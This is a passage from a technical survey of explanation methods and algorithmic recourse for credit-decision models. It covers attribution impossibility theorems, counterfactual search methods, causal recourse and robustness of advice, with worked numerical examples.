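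Linear models qualify because they approve everything on one side of a flat boundary. The invented lender also qualifies, even though its score jumps, because it approves exactly the people with an income of at least 2 and a utilisation of at most 0.5, which is a convex set. The applicant's vector is zero for income and −0.4 for utilisation, and similar applicants get similar vectors. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the surrogate's mistake of pointing this applicant to income was unavoidable.

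Recourse and continuity conflict when refused people have approved inputs on opposite sides of them. Suppose a model refuses everyone inside a circle and approves everyone outside it. The nearest approved point is straight outwards, so two people close to the centre but on opposite sides of it are sent to opposite points of the circle, a full diameter apart. For a person exactly at the centre, every point on the circle is equally near. The theorem therefore applies to counterfactual explanations too. If they find the nearest approved point, they always provide recourse where it exists, but they lose continuity.

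### The profile-picture test

Fokkema and colleagues tried the methods on 53 greyscale profile pictures, each showing a person against a background. The model squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and accepts the picture if the result is at least 5,961. This requires a difference of about 77 on a scale from 0 to 255. The function is x² again, where x is the difference in brightness. Slope-based methods give a blank map for a picture with no contrast, although making either the person or the background lighter or darker would help. LIME and SHAP also failed to point towards acceptance for some pictures.

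A small calculation shows one way attributions can fail. Treat the person and the background as two features, with brightness 100 and 80. If missing parts turn black, SHAP gives the person +2,000 and the background −1,600. Following these values means lightening the person and darkening the background, and the picture passes once the difference in brightness has changed by 57. If missing parts turn white, the values are −3,100 and +3,500. Following these means darkening the person and lightening the background, which removes the contrast and then rebuilds it with the background brighter, so the difference has to change by 97. A LIME surrogate fitted to the same four pictures, equally weighted, gives the same numbers as SHAP.

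For a user who can change the difference by only 60, one filling gives good advice and the other gives bad advice. A better choice of filling would fix this, but no filling would help with the jump at zero contrast.

### Three ways out

Fokkema and colleagues discuss accepting the jumps as one option. This may do an individual applicant little harm, since each person still gets advice that works, but it is harder to defend to two similar people who compare their letters. Leofante and Potyka (2023) add a fairness concern in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, which is that someone can manipulate certain non-robust explainers to give particular groups better explanations.

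Another option is to describe the input using features that the model's output depends on in a simple way. If the feature in the profile-picture example were the amount of contrast, the advice would always be to increase it, but the user would still have to choose how.

The third is to offer several options. In the x² example, the explanation would list "left", "right" or both. An option is removed from the list at −0.75 or 0.75, but at least one of the listed options always remains after a small step.

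Leofante and Potyka analyze an exhaustive explainer for counterfactuals. For a refused person x, it returns every approved point whose distance from x is within ε of the smallest possible distance. They prove that if two refused people are less than ε/2 apart, the nearest approved point for one is always on the other's list. By the triangle inequality, that point is less than ε/2 farther from the second person than from the first. The second person's own smallest distance is at most ε/2 shorter than the first's, so the point's distance from the second person exceeds that minimum by less than ε.

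The guarantee covers only the nearest points, and others can drop off the list after a tiny change in the input. The list can also be infinite. With ε = 0.2, someone 0.1 from the centre of a circle of radius 1 would get every point on the circle. Leofante and Potyka therefore build a short list by leaving out candidates too similar to those already on it. In their experiments this was more robust than DiCE, the search tool that missed many routes to approval in the FICO data. But the full guarantee does not apply to a short list, and the reader has to understand that any one of the options is enough.

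### Attributions that must add up

The second theorem does not require continuity. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) consider methods that meet two conditions:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average of f over a baseline, such as the training data.
- Linearity: the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their attributions, so if f adds up a separate function of each feature, the method can treat each function on its own.

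SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a rich enough class of models, attributions with these two properties can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how f responds to a change in a feature.

Suppose three lenders use only income. Incomes in the baseline are spread evenly from 0 to 8, and the applicant earns 3.

| Score | Score at 3 | Average score | Attribution | If the applicant earns slightly more |
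|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(income, 4)/10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Score rises |
| 0.6 − min(income, 4)/10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Score falls |
| 0.3 for everyone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | No change |

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is zero for all three lenders. The shared value need not be zero. If each lender adds 0.2 to the scores of people earning more than 6, each average rises by 0.05 and each attribution becomes −0.05, although the scores near the applicant have not changed.

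The general proof uses the same freedom. A rich class contains models with any chosen behaviour near x, and their behaviour elsewhere can be adjusted to give the attribution any chosen value. Suppose an analyst uses a rule to decide from the attribution whether the score rises. The two lenders have the same attribution, so if the rule returns "yes" with probability p for the first, it does the same for the second. It is therefore right with probability p for one and 1 − p for the other, and these add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

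"Rich enough" means, roughly, that the class includes piecewise linear functions with enough pieces, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The baseline must also include inputs outside the region that the question is about. The result does not apply to linear models, because a reader who knows that f is linear can recover the slope by dividing the attribution by the difference between the person's value and the baseline average.

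The result is about the worst case, so SHAP may do better than random guessing on the models lenders use. But it can fail even on simple functions, such as the curves of the form axⁿ − x that Bilodeau and colleagues use. With f(x) = x² − x and a baseline of 0, the attribution is x² − x. This is negative for every x between 0 and 1, although f rises from 0.5 onwards. For inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope a quarter of the time.

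### Whether LIME escapes

Bilodeau and colleagues list LIME among the methods that are not both complete and linear, so their theorem doesn't cover it. (Kernel SHAP is covered, because it computes Shapley values.) Even so, with its default bins and a wide kernel, LIME gives income a coefficient of zero for all three lenders, as it did for the invented lender. The coefficient depends on scores far from the applicant, so it can be shifted in the same way.

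With narrow sampling, C-LIME gives the three lenders different slopes (0.1, −0.1 and 0), but these slopes still can't be relied on to predict the effect of larger changes.

Other researchers have deliberately dropped the theorem's conditions. *Prospector Heads* (2024) introduces an attribution method for large models that is neither complete nor linear, and cites the theorem as a main reason for this design. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the method, but researchers still have to test whether its attributions predict f's response.

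### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the task exactly and then querying f. To find out whether the score rises when income goes up by as much as 1, the analyst evaluates f at many points in that range. They derive how many evaluations are enough, which is about 20,000 in one of their calculations. Checking a single specified change takes only two evaluations, one at x and one at the new input.

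This is the same check that exposed the bad advice from the invented lender's surrogate, and it works for any f. The work required depends on how broad the question is. In practice, the lender or an auditor would have to run it.

### How often real models meet these cases

Neither theorem establishes how often the conflict occurs. Fokkema and colleagues point out that even quadratic functions produce it, so most kinds of model used in practice can too, but this does not show that a given lender's model does so often.

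At least one real example, from a credit model, comes close to the x² example. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant whom an XGBoost model would have approved at a utilisation below 0.504 or between 0.651 and 0.677. Suppose other people match this applicant except that their utilisation lies between those two ranges, and they can change only their utilisation, by at most 0.1. Those below about 0.55 can succeed only by lowering it, those above about 0.60 only by raising it, and those in between by doing either. If the lender rules out advice to raise utilisation, the conflict goes away, but the people above about 0.60 are left without recourse.

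The theorems probably don't explain most of the failures measured in lending, because those failures were also common with logistic regression, and neither theorem implies failure for that kind of model.

Evidence from written rules suggests another reason why pointing to one feature often falls short. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations that language models give for denied requests under seven rule systems. It looks at denials that have at least two reasons even when the request stays fixed. In six of the systems, 95% to 100% of these denials had no single correct reason that gave recourse. Under the rules for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, 2,176 of 3,108 denials had two or more reasons, because each disqualifying condition is enough on its own. Neither theorem covers this problem, since one vector could point to all the necessary changes together. But a short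 list of reasons fails unless it makes clear that all of them have to change.

### Later results

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues, in response to Bilodeau and colleagues, that attribution can fail for much simpler functions than theirs, with only one group of correlated features. Suppose a model scores 1 if an applicant supplies two documents and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of no documents, SHAP gives each document 0.5. Adding up these attributions predicts a score of 0.5 for an applicant who supplies only one document, but the true score is 0. The paper proposes attributing scores to groups of features, so the pair would get 1 and neither document would get anything alone.

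*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" now means that it puts every pair of features in order. The proof has been checked in Lean. When features are strongly correlated, training can produce equally good models that rely on them in opposite orders; one might rely more on card balance and another more on credit utilisation. A ranking must then either change between the models or be wrong about at least one of them. The alternative is to leave the two features unranked, which may be the most useful answer for an applicant, since it avoids presenting an accident of training as a reason to tackle one debt problem before the other.

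The broadest recent results come from Günther and colleagues, who ask whether an explanation narrows down f's predictions at all. They prove that SHAP values are uninformative if f could be a decision tree of any depth, but become informative if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow. Collecting explanations for more people does not help, because the negative result holds for any finite number of them. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying further information with the explanation, such as how robust f is. A lender could do this by publishing a limit on the depth of its trees or on the steepness of its score. Applicants would learn something from either limit that they could not learn from the attribution alone.

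## Computing a change that reverses the decision

An attribution leaves the applicant to work out what to do with it. A counterfactual search looks directly for a changed input that f approves, in five steps:

1. State which features the person can change, in which direction and how far.
2. Choose a cost that measures how hard each change is.
3. Search for the cheapest feasible change that leads to approval.
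4. Query f at the changed input to confirm the result.
5. Repeat the search to find other options.

For the invented lender's applicant, if income can rise from 3 to 4.5 and utilisation can only fall, the answer is to cut utilisation from 0.9 to 0.5. With two features, we can find this by trying every combination. Twenty features with ten possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations, so larger problems need a better search method.

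### How the distance makes the change sparse

Wachter and colleagues look for a counterfactual x′ by solving

argmin over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the wanted score and d measures how far x′ is from x. The search starts from a random x′ and adjusts it to reduce the total, raising λ until the score is close enough to y′. It can settle on a change that is cheap only compared with similar changes, so they run it from several starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternatives.

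Their optimiser follows the slope of f, which a black box does not supply. Growing-sphere searches and genetic algorithms need only queries.

The squared term also penalises scores above the target. The invented lender gives a score of exactly 0.5 only to people with an income of 2 and a utilisation of at most 0.5. Requiring the search to match the target exactly would therefore produce advice that the applicant should earn less. A loss that is zero for every approved input avoids this.

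For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. Dividing by it means that a change adds little to the total distance if people commonly differ by that much. The sum of absolute differences is an L1 distance, which favours changing few features.

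Suppose a score has to rise by 0.5 and, in these scaled units, each unit of savings adds 0.2 and each unit of income adds 0.1. Under L1, each unit of change adds the same amount to the distance, however far the feature has already moved, so the smallest sufficient change raises savings by 2.5 units and leaves income alone. If the distance adds up squared differences instead, each further unit of change in the same feature adds more than the last. The smallest sufficient change is then spread across both features, raising savings by 2 units and income by 1.

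Wachter and colleagues compared distances on their model of law students' grades. One white student had a predicted grade below average, and they asked what would make it average:

| Distance | Earlier grade average | Entrance exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Student's actual values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences, not scaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| L1, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

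Without scaling, the search tends to change the grade average because its values are smaller, and it produces an impossible average of 8.4. Only the L1 distance leaves the grade average unchanged.

An L1 distance keeps down the number of features that the person has to change, while K limits how many features appear in the surrogate's description of f. A counterfactual may therefore change only one feature even when the model uses hundreds, and a surrogate with five features may describe a refusal that no change to those five would reverse.

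A short counterfactual is also poor evidence about the features it leaves unchanged. The L1 counterfactuals for white students did not change race, although the model used it. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn against treating a feature's absence from a counterfactual as proof that it was irrelevant. A developer checking whether a model relies on race would need other tests.

### An integer program for linear models

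If f is linear, a solver can find the smallest permitted change and prove that it is the smallest. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches $200,000, which is $25,000 short.

The integer program from Ustun and colleagues gives each actionable feature a list of permitted changes, each with a cost. An on/off switch stands for each entry, and at most one switch per feature can be on. The solver minimises the total cost subject to

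Σ w_j a_j ≥ shortfall

where w_j is the model's weight on feature j and a_j is the chosen change. In their experiments this took less than 0.1 seconds per person.

The solver can also prove that no recourse exists. Suppose this applicant can raise their salary by at most $10,000 and add at most $2,500 to their savings. The largest possible gain is 10,000 + 5 × 2,500 = $22,500, which is too little, so no permitted change gets them the loan. The proof depends on the limits, so Ustun and colleagues recommend loose ones, which let the solver return a drastic change with a high cost instead of reporting that recourse is impossible.

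The cost of a change can be measured in percentiles of the population. One measure is the largest percentile shift in any feature, so if the lowest cost of a successful change is 0.25, every successful change moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. Another measure assigns higher costs to changes near the top of a feature's range, so moving income from the 90th to the 95th percentile costs about 6.6 times as much as moving it from the 50th to the 55th.

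To offer several options, the program excludes the combination of features it has just changed and runs again. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list a flipset. One of their examples, for a 28-year-old, includes increasing the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. This change improves the model's prediction for the applicant, and no constraint ruled it out. A lender therefore has to state the permitted direction of change for every feature, not just obvious ones such as age.

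Ustun and colleagues also used the program to audit models. On data about 30,000 credit-card customers, they trained logistic regressions with increasingly strong lasso penalties, which leave fewer features in the model. Accuracy barely changed, but the strongest penalties left some people without recourse, and the median cost for those who had it rose from 0.20 to 0.39. A sparser model is easier to read, but it may have dropped the features that people could change. The people without recourse were held back by a feature that recorded whether they had ever defaulted, and recording only recent defaults would let them recover.

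### Running the program on a surrogate

When f is not linear, Ustun and colleagues suggest giving the program a local linear approximation of the kind LIME fits. They warn that this approach may find useful changes but cannot prove that none exist.

The surrogate fitted near the invented lender's applicant, g = 0.1 × income, produces both kinds of error. If income can rise to at most 4.5, g never exceeds 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the program reports that no recourse exists. But under f the applicant can get the loan by cutting utilisation to 0.5. If income can rise to 6, the program returns the same bad target as before, an income of 5.

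One query to f is enough to detect a bad proposal, but a bad proof that no change would work is much harder to detect because it covers every point the person could reach. A proof about the surrogate g applies to f only if g's error is bounded. If g is within e of f at every reachable point, and always stays below the threshold minus e, then f refuses all of those points. Here the error reaches 0.3 at an income of 4 and a utilisation of 0.5, so g would have to stay below 0.2 at every reachable point, but it is already 0.3 at x. The guarantee regions of Havasi and colleagues do not provide such a bound either, because they allow exceptions in 1% of the region, and f could approve the person at one of those exceptions.

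If there are too many reachable points to query them all, an auditor who needs a proof about f has to give the solver f itself, which requires access to the model's internals.

### Fitting the surrogate to counterfactual points

CLEAR, a method by White and d'Avila Garcez, reverses the order by finding counterfactuals before it fits the regression. They argue for keeping the regression because a counterfactual alone does not explain how the features interact. For example, years in a job might matter only for people on low salaries.

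CLEAR draws its samples equally from three bands of f's output. The higher-scoring runs also added the true answers to the regression's data, giving each one ten times the weight of an ordinary sample. On the diabetes data, adding only about three of these points per person raised the share of accurate answers from 57% to 77%.

Improving accuracy also makes the explanation longer. Without the added points, the share of accurate answers on the diabetes data rose from 42% with eight terms to 62% with twenty, and some of those terms were squares or products of features.

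A surrogate can give the wrong target even if it passes through the counterfactual. For the invented lender, a straight line through the applicant (utilisation 0.9, score 0.3) and the counterfactual (0.5, 0.6) crosses the threshold at a utilisation of 0.63, where f's output is still a refusal. CLEAR would report the gap between 0.63 and 0.5 as an error. The applicant should use the 0.5 that came from f and treat the line as a rough approximation.

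LIME-C, summarised in the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), uses LIME's weights to guide a counterfactual search, removing features in order of importance until the decision flips. This saves queries when the ranking is good, but a bad ranking makes the list of changes longer than necessary.

*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) points out that LIME and CLEAR both assume people can change each feature independently. The integer program makes the same assumption unless someone adds the links between features.

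### When one change causes another

Karimi and colleagues show that assuming salary and savings are independent overstates the raise their applicant needs. If savings stay at $25,000, the salary has to reach $100,000. But if people save 30% of any extra salary, each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the total, so a raise of $10,000 covers the shortfall and a salary of $85,000 is enough.

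They compute this with a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each feature depends on others. Here the equation is savings = 0.3 × salary + u, where u covers everything else that affects this person's savings. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out u from the person's current values: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, 85,000.
3. Recompute what depends on it: savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

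The total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, and the lender approves. The search looks for the action that takes the least effort, not the approved point nearest to x. By its measure, this raise takes about half the effort of adding $5,000 directly to savings, although adding to savings ends at a point closer to x.

The earlier proof that no recourse exists also fails under the causal model. The integer program found no recourse when the raise was limited to $10,000 and direct additions to savings to $2,500, but the raise alone is enough because it also adds $3,000 to savings. A feature can therefore change by more than a person can change it directly. Karimi and colleagues make a similar distinction using credit scores. Nobody can change their credit score directly, but it changes when they act on other things, so a search that holds it fixed can miss real options.

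Ignoring causal effects can also produce advice that fails. Suppose better-paid jobs are in more expensive cities, and each extra dollar of salary lowers savings by 10 cents. Raising the salary to $100,000 then reduces savings to $22,500 and gives a total of $212,500, so the lender refuses again. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, counterfactual advice is guaranteed to work only if the features it changes do not affect other features.

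The required salary also depends on the type of action. If relatives give the applicant $2,500 and the applicant goes on saving as before, a salary of $80,000 is enough. If the search instead treats savings as fixed at $27,500 after the gift, the required salary is $87,500.

On German credit data, Karimi and colleagues' causal search advised a 32-year-old man to wait a year and borrow $800 less, whereas the search that ignored causes advised him to wait six years. Across 50 people refused credit, advice that ignored causes required 39% more effort on average when f was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Nobody actually followed the advice, and whether the causal actions work and how much effort they save both depend on equations that the researchers fitted to the same data. Their measure of effort also doesn't count knock-on changes, although someone who saves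 30% of a raise gives up spending that money.

### When nobody knows the causal graph

A wrong causal model can lead to worse advice than no causal model. If the applicant actually saves only 10% of extra salary, a raise to $85,000 brings savings to $26,000 and the total to $215,000, so the lender refuses. The cautious target of $100,000 works for any savings rate of zero or more. An adviser unsure of the rate can look for the smallest change that succeeds under every plausible value. This change is larger than the one the causal model recommends, but more reliable.

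Data alone may not be enough to estimate how much a raise adds to savings. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that learning the equations from data requires assuming that no hidden factor affects several features at once, and that this assumption is often unrealistic. For example, if people in some professions both earn more and inherit more, salary and savings rise together partly because of inheritance, and a regression overstates the effect of a raise.

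Wachter and colleagues chose not to use causal models. They argue that lenders would find it extremely hard to build an accurate one and explain it to the public, and that a person checking their file for mistakes doesn't need one. They are right about mistakes, since correcting a wrongly recorded salary doesn't change the person's savings, but their argument doesn't cover someone who plans to earn more, because a higher salary may change their savings too.

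According to *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026), researchers who cannot recover the causal relations often use plausibility instead, preferring changed inputs that resemble real people. This rules out a 24-year-old with 20 years of credit history. But a profile with a salary of $85,000 and savings of $28,000 is equally plausible whether the raise produces the savings or the applicant has to save the money separately.

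### Routes through realistic profiles

The nearest approved point often lies in a region with few real people. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, object to recommending such a point because no precedent suggests that a person can reach it. They add that models tend to be less reliable where they had little training data, so an applicant who followed the advice might get the loan and then default.

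FACE finds an approved record and a path to it through the training data. It links each training record to similar records, leaving out links that would require an impossible change, such as a lower age. In the experiments, each link's weight is its length times −log(p), where p is the estimated density of the data at the link's midpoint. A direct step of length 2 through a region with density 0.01 has a weight of 9.2, while a detour of length 3 through a region with density 0.3 has a weight of 3.6, so FACE takes the detour. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the path with the lowest total weight to a record that f approves with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region.

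The steps can help an applicant who can't double their salary at once but could first gain a qualification. However, each record on the path usually belongs to a different person, so the path does not show that anyone has followed it. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE only on an artificial dataset and on images of digits.

FACE also needs the training records, and comparing every pair takes a lot of memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) could run FACE on only a sample of its data. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2025) builds the path one step at a time from local information, partly to avoid exposing the whole dataset.

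### Several different options

One person may be able to repay a debt while another finds it easier to borrow less, so a single cheapest change will not suit everyone. DiCE, introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), searches for a whole set of options at once. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) gives its objective as

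Σ [loss(x′_i) + λ₁ d(x, x′_i)] − λ₂ det(S)

where the sum runs over the options. The loss pushes each option towards approval, the distance keeps it near x, and the determinant rewards variety. S is a table of similarities, in which two options at distance t have a similarity of 1/(1 + t). For two options the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity, so it is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if they are one unit apart.

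Rewarding variety can push the options towards changes that nobody can make. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, avoid a separate reward for variety by sampling the options. They first learn p⁺, the distribution of features among people with good outcomes. For a refused person x they then sample from

p(x′ | x) ∝ p⁺(x′) · exp(−δ × total change − ν × number of features changed)

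Suppose one profile is three times as common as another among people with good outcomes, but its penalty in the exponent is larger by 2. The more common profile then has 3 × e⁻² = 0.41 times the weight of the rarer one, so the rarer one is more likely to be drawn. The penalty is a sum over features, and p⁺ is built from sums and products, so a computer can calculate the new distribution exactly without further training.

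The method also fixes the features that cannot change and limits the direction in which others can change before it samples. It draws up to 10,000 candidates and discards those that f classifies as refusals or that break known causal rules. It then groups the rest and returns one candidate from each group.

Sabu and colleagues compared this with DiCE and with two versions of an integer program: LiCE, which takes likelihood into account, and MIO, which doesn't. These three methods could return up to ten options per person. The table shows the percentage of people who got at least one feasible option, and the average number of distinct combinations of features among the options.

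| Method | Adult: served | Adult: combinations | German credit: served | German credit: combinations | Give Me Some Credit: served | Give Me Some Credit: combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 59.8% | 5.80 | 0.6% | 5.00 | 100% | 4.75 |
| LiCE | 89.1% | 1.00 | 99.1% | 1.18 | 100% | 1.00 |
| MIO | 97.0% | 2.45 | 99.1% | 7.72 | 100% | 8.62 |
| Recourse distribution | 100% | 2.52 | 100% | 3.36 | 100% | 1.83 |

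Only 0.4% of DiCE's suggestions on the German data respected the limits on what people can change. LiCE returned ten options that nearly always changed the same features. MIO offered more variety than the new method on both credit datasets, but its options were much less likely under p⁺.

The new method's options had the best average likelihood on the two credit datasets, and LiCE's had the best on Adult, a census dataset. This comparison is biased toward the new method, which samples from a version of the same p⁺ that Sabu and colleagues used to measure likelihood. The share of people served is stronger evidence because it depends on f and the stated constraints. Sampling cannot prove that no recourse exists. Between 18% and 71% of the samples were usable, depending on the dataset, but stricter constraints would lower that share.

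### What one person can do

Constraints such as "age cannot fall" apply to everyone, but many limits are personal. A carer may be unable to work longer hours, and someone who needs a car for work may be unable to borrow less. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, separate hard constraints, which rule out changing a feature for a particular person, from soft ones, which make changing it harder. They propose that, before the search, people mark the features they cannot change and then rank or score the rest by difficulty.

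One experiment used a partly simulated loan dataset to measure the effect of hard constraints. The dataset had four features that people can generally change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. For each simulated person, a random selection of these could be changed. An exhaustive search using the true causal equations accepted only plausible profiles, meaning those at least as likely as the person's current one. A faster neural network favored plausible profiles but did not require them.

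| Features the person can change | Exhaustive search: people with a plausible route | Fast method: people whose advice works | Fast method: people with a plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

An audit that assumes everyone can change all four features would report that nearly everyone has recourse. Among people who can change only one, about a fifth have recourse if the result has to be plausible. Cheon and colleagues likewise found that most refused applicants in the FICO data could not reverse the refusal by changing a single feature. The fast method has a high success rate, but it increasingly directs people to unusual profiles. The average cost of the advice rose only slightly, so cost alone would not reveal this problem.

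Soft constraints did less damage. Without people's rankings, the fast method produced advice that required 85.2% of them to change at least one of the features they found hardest to change. Weighting the cost by the rankings cut this to 2.9%, and the advice still worked for 99.6% of people. But the share with plausible results dropped from 88.6% to 53.2%. A ranking also cannot show that a change is impossible, so Budde and colleagues recommend asking about that separately.

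Personal limits can also hide unfairness. In a further simulation, Budde and colleagues assigned people a race that affected only which two features they were likely to be able to change, not the decision or any other feature. The plausibility of the advice and the effort it required then differed between racial groups, although an audit that gave everyone the same options would have found no effect of race. The preferences in all these tests were simulated, so the tests show how such gaps can arise but not how large they are among real applicants. For people who have no workable change, Budde and colleagues suggest outside help, such as government support.

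## Whether the advice still works after the person acts

Querying f at the changed input shows whether the advice works today for someone who follows it exactly. But an applicant may need a year to pay off a debt. By then the lender may have a new model, the debt may be a little larger than planned, or other people may have followed the same advice and taken the available loans. The change may also raise the score without making the applicant more likely to repay, and lenders have good reason to stop rewarding such changes.

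### When the lender retrains the model

To test whether the advice still works after the person acts, an analyst can save the advice, retrain the model on later data and query the new model at the recommended inputs. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju did this with three datasets in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). For German credit records, they used a corrected version of the records as the later data. For US small-business loans they added the years after 2006, and for Portuguese students they added a second school.

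Their remedy, ROAR (RObust Algorithmic Recourse), looks for advice that survives the worst of a set of small changes to the model:

argmin over x″, max over δ, of ℓ(g_(w+δ)(x″), 1) + λ c(x, x″)

Here x″ is the recommended input, g is a linear model with weights w, and δ is a change to those weights within a stated limit. The loss ℓ is small when g classifies x″ favorably, c is the cost of changing the person's input to x″, and λ sets how much that cost counts. The search alternates between finding the δ that raises the loss most for the current x″ and adjusting x″ to withstand that δ.

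Suppose a score is 0.5 × savings and approval requires a score of 1, so savings of 2 are enough. If retraining could lower the weight to 0.4, the applicant needs savings of 2.5. The worst δ is easy to find when g is linear, but *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that for more complex models a search may find only a local worst case.

When f is a neural network, Upadhyay and colleagues fit a LIME surrogate near the applicant and run ROAR on the surrogate. This adds a source of error, because the surrogate may differ from f even before anyone retrains the model, and δ covers only changes to the surrogate's weights. The table shows the percentage of people for whom the advice worked, with an L1 cost. The integer program, from Ustun and colleagues, also needs a LIME surrogate for the network.

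| Data and model | Integer program, original model | Integer program, retrained | ROAR, original model | ROAR, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression | 100 | 53 | 100 | 94 |
| Business loans, logistic regression | 100 | 16 | 99 | 98 |
| Students, logistic regression | 100 | 43 | 100 | 67 |
| German credit, neural network | 16 | 31 | 78 | 72 |
| Business loans, neural network | 59 | 65 | 98 | 97 |
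| Students, neural network | 76 | 83 | 100 | 97 |

With logistic regression, retraining invalidated much of the ordinary advice but far less of ROAR's. With the neural network, most of the failures occurred before retraining. On the German data, the integer program's advice worked for only 16% of people on the original model, and retraining did not lower that figure. The method from Wachter and colleagues, which follows the network's own slopes, worked for everyone on the original model but for only 47% after retraining. ROAR's safety margin also compensates for some of the surrogate's error, but 22% of its advice still failed before retraining.

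The margin makes the advice harder to follow. On the German data with the network, ROAR's changes had an average recourse cost of 1.83, against 0.38 for the integer program. The business-loan results are also weak evidence about real lending, because the features included the date and amount of any write-off, which a lender learns only after a default.

*ElliCE* (2026) instead looks for advice that works across all the models that fit the data almost equally well. It approximates this set with an ellipsoid, which allows large changes to weights that the data barely determine and only small changes to the others. The ellipsoid does not cover a retrained model that fits the old data badly because the world has changed.

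### When the person follows the advice only roughly

Someone who aims for a raise of $500 may get $480. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, define the invalidation rate as the probability that f refuses a person who lands near the recommended input instead of exactly on it. If the score is linear and every feature has independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, then

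invalidation rate = 1 − Φ(s / (σ‖∇f‖))

where s is how far the recommended input scores above the threshold, ‖∇f‖ is the steepness of the score, and Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. Advice that stops exactly at the threshold has s = 0 and fails half the time.

The lender in Karimi and colleagues' example adds five times an applicant's savings to their salary, and the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 if their savings stay at $25,000. If the salary and savings they end up with each have a standard deviation of $1,000 around the planned amounts, the total has a standard deviation of 1,000 × √(1² + 5²), or about $5,100.

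| Risk of refusal | Margin above the threshold | Salary to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $6,500 | $106,500 |
| 1% | $11,900 | $111,900 |

The first $6,500 lowers the risk by 40 percentage points, but the next $5,400 lowers it by only nine. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore let the applicant choose the highest acceptable risk, and their method, PROBE, searches for a small change that keeps the risk within that limit.

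Pawelczyk and colleagues tested PROBE on three datasets with a target failure risk of 35% and with errors in following the advice of about a tenth of each feature's range. PROBE's advice failed 24% to 35% of the time, compared with 43% to 50% for the method from Wachter and colleagues. On census data with logistic regression, ROAR's advice almost never failed, but it required larger changes, averaging 3.56 against 1.56 for PROBE. PROBE's changes were smaller partly because it allowed a 35% risk of failure, which many applicants would not accept. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, ROAR found a working change for only 6% of people, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect its local linear approximation is the cause.

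Their own formula also relies on the local slope, so it can miss a nearby jump in the score. The invented lender gives the applicant a score of 0.6 at a utilisation of 0.5. Because that is well above the threshold and the score is flat in utilisation there, the formula puts the risk near zero. But if the applicant's actual utilisation varies around the target with a standard deviation of 0.05, it has a 50% chance of ending up above 0.5, where the score falls back to 0.3. Aiming for 0.42 cuts the risk to about 5%. Querying f at random points around the target reveals the jump, and Pawelczyk and colleagues provide a version of PROBE that uses sampling, as well as one for trees.

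### When places are limited

A margin helps less if the threshold depends on who else applies. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example with four applicants and two places. The lowest accepted score is 0.51, so both rejected applicants raise their scores to about 0.51 and reapply. Two new people apply, one with a higher score, so one of the reapplicants is rejected again.

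Their simulation repeats this over many rounds. In each round new people arrive, the system accepts a fixed number of the highest scorers, and everyone else receives advice meant to stay valid for T rounds. People may give up, especially after several rejections or when the advice demands large changes. Those who continue may fail to make a change, and they may wait before reapplying. Ceccon and colleagues measure two things:

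- Reliability is the share of people accepted among those who carried out the advice in full and reapplied.
- Feasibility is the share of recently rejected people who manage to carry out the advice in full and reapply in a given round.

Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in the simulation. One part learns which target score to recommend, given who has applied and what advice they received. Another learns which features to change to reach that score, favouring those that people find easier to change.

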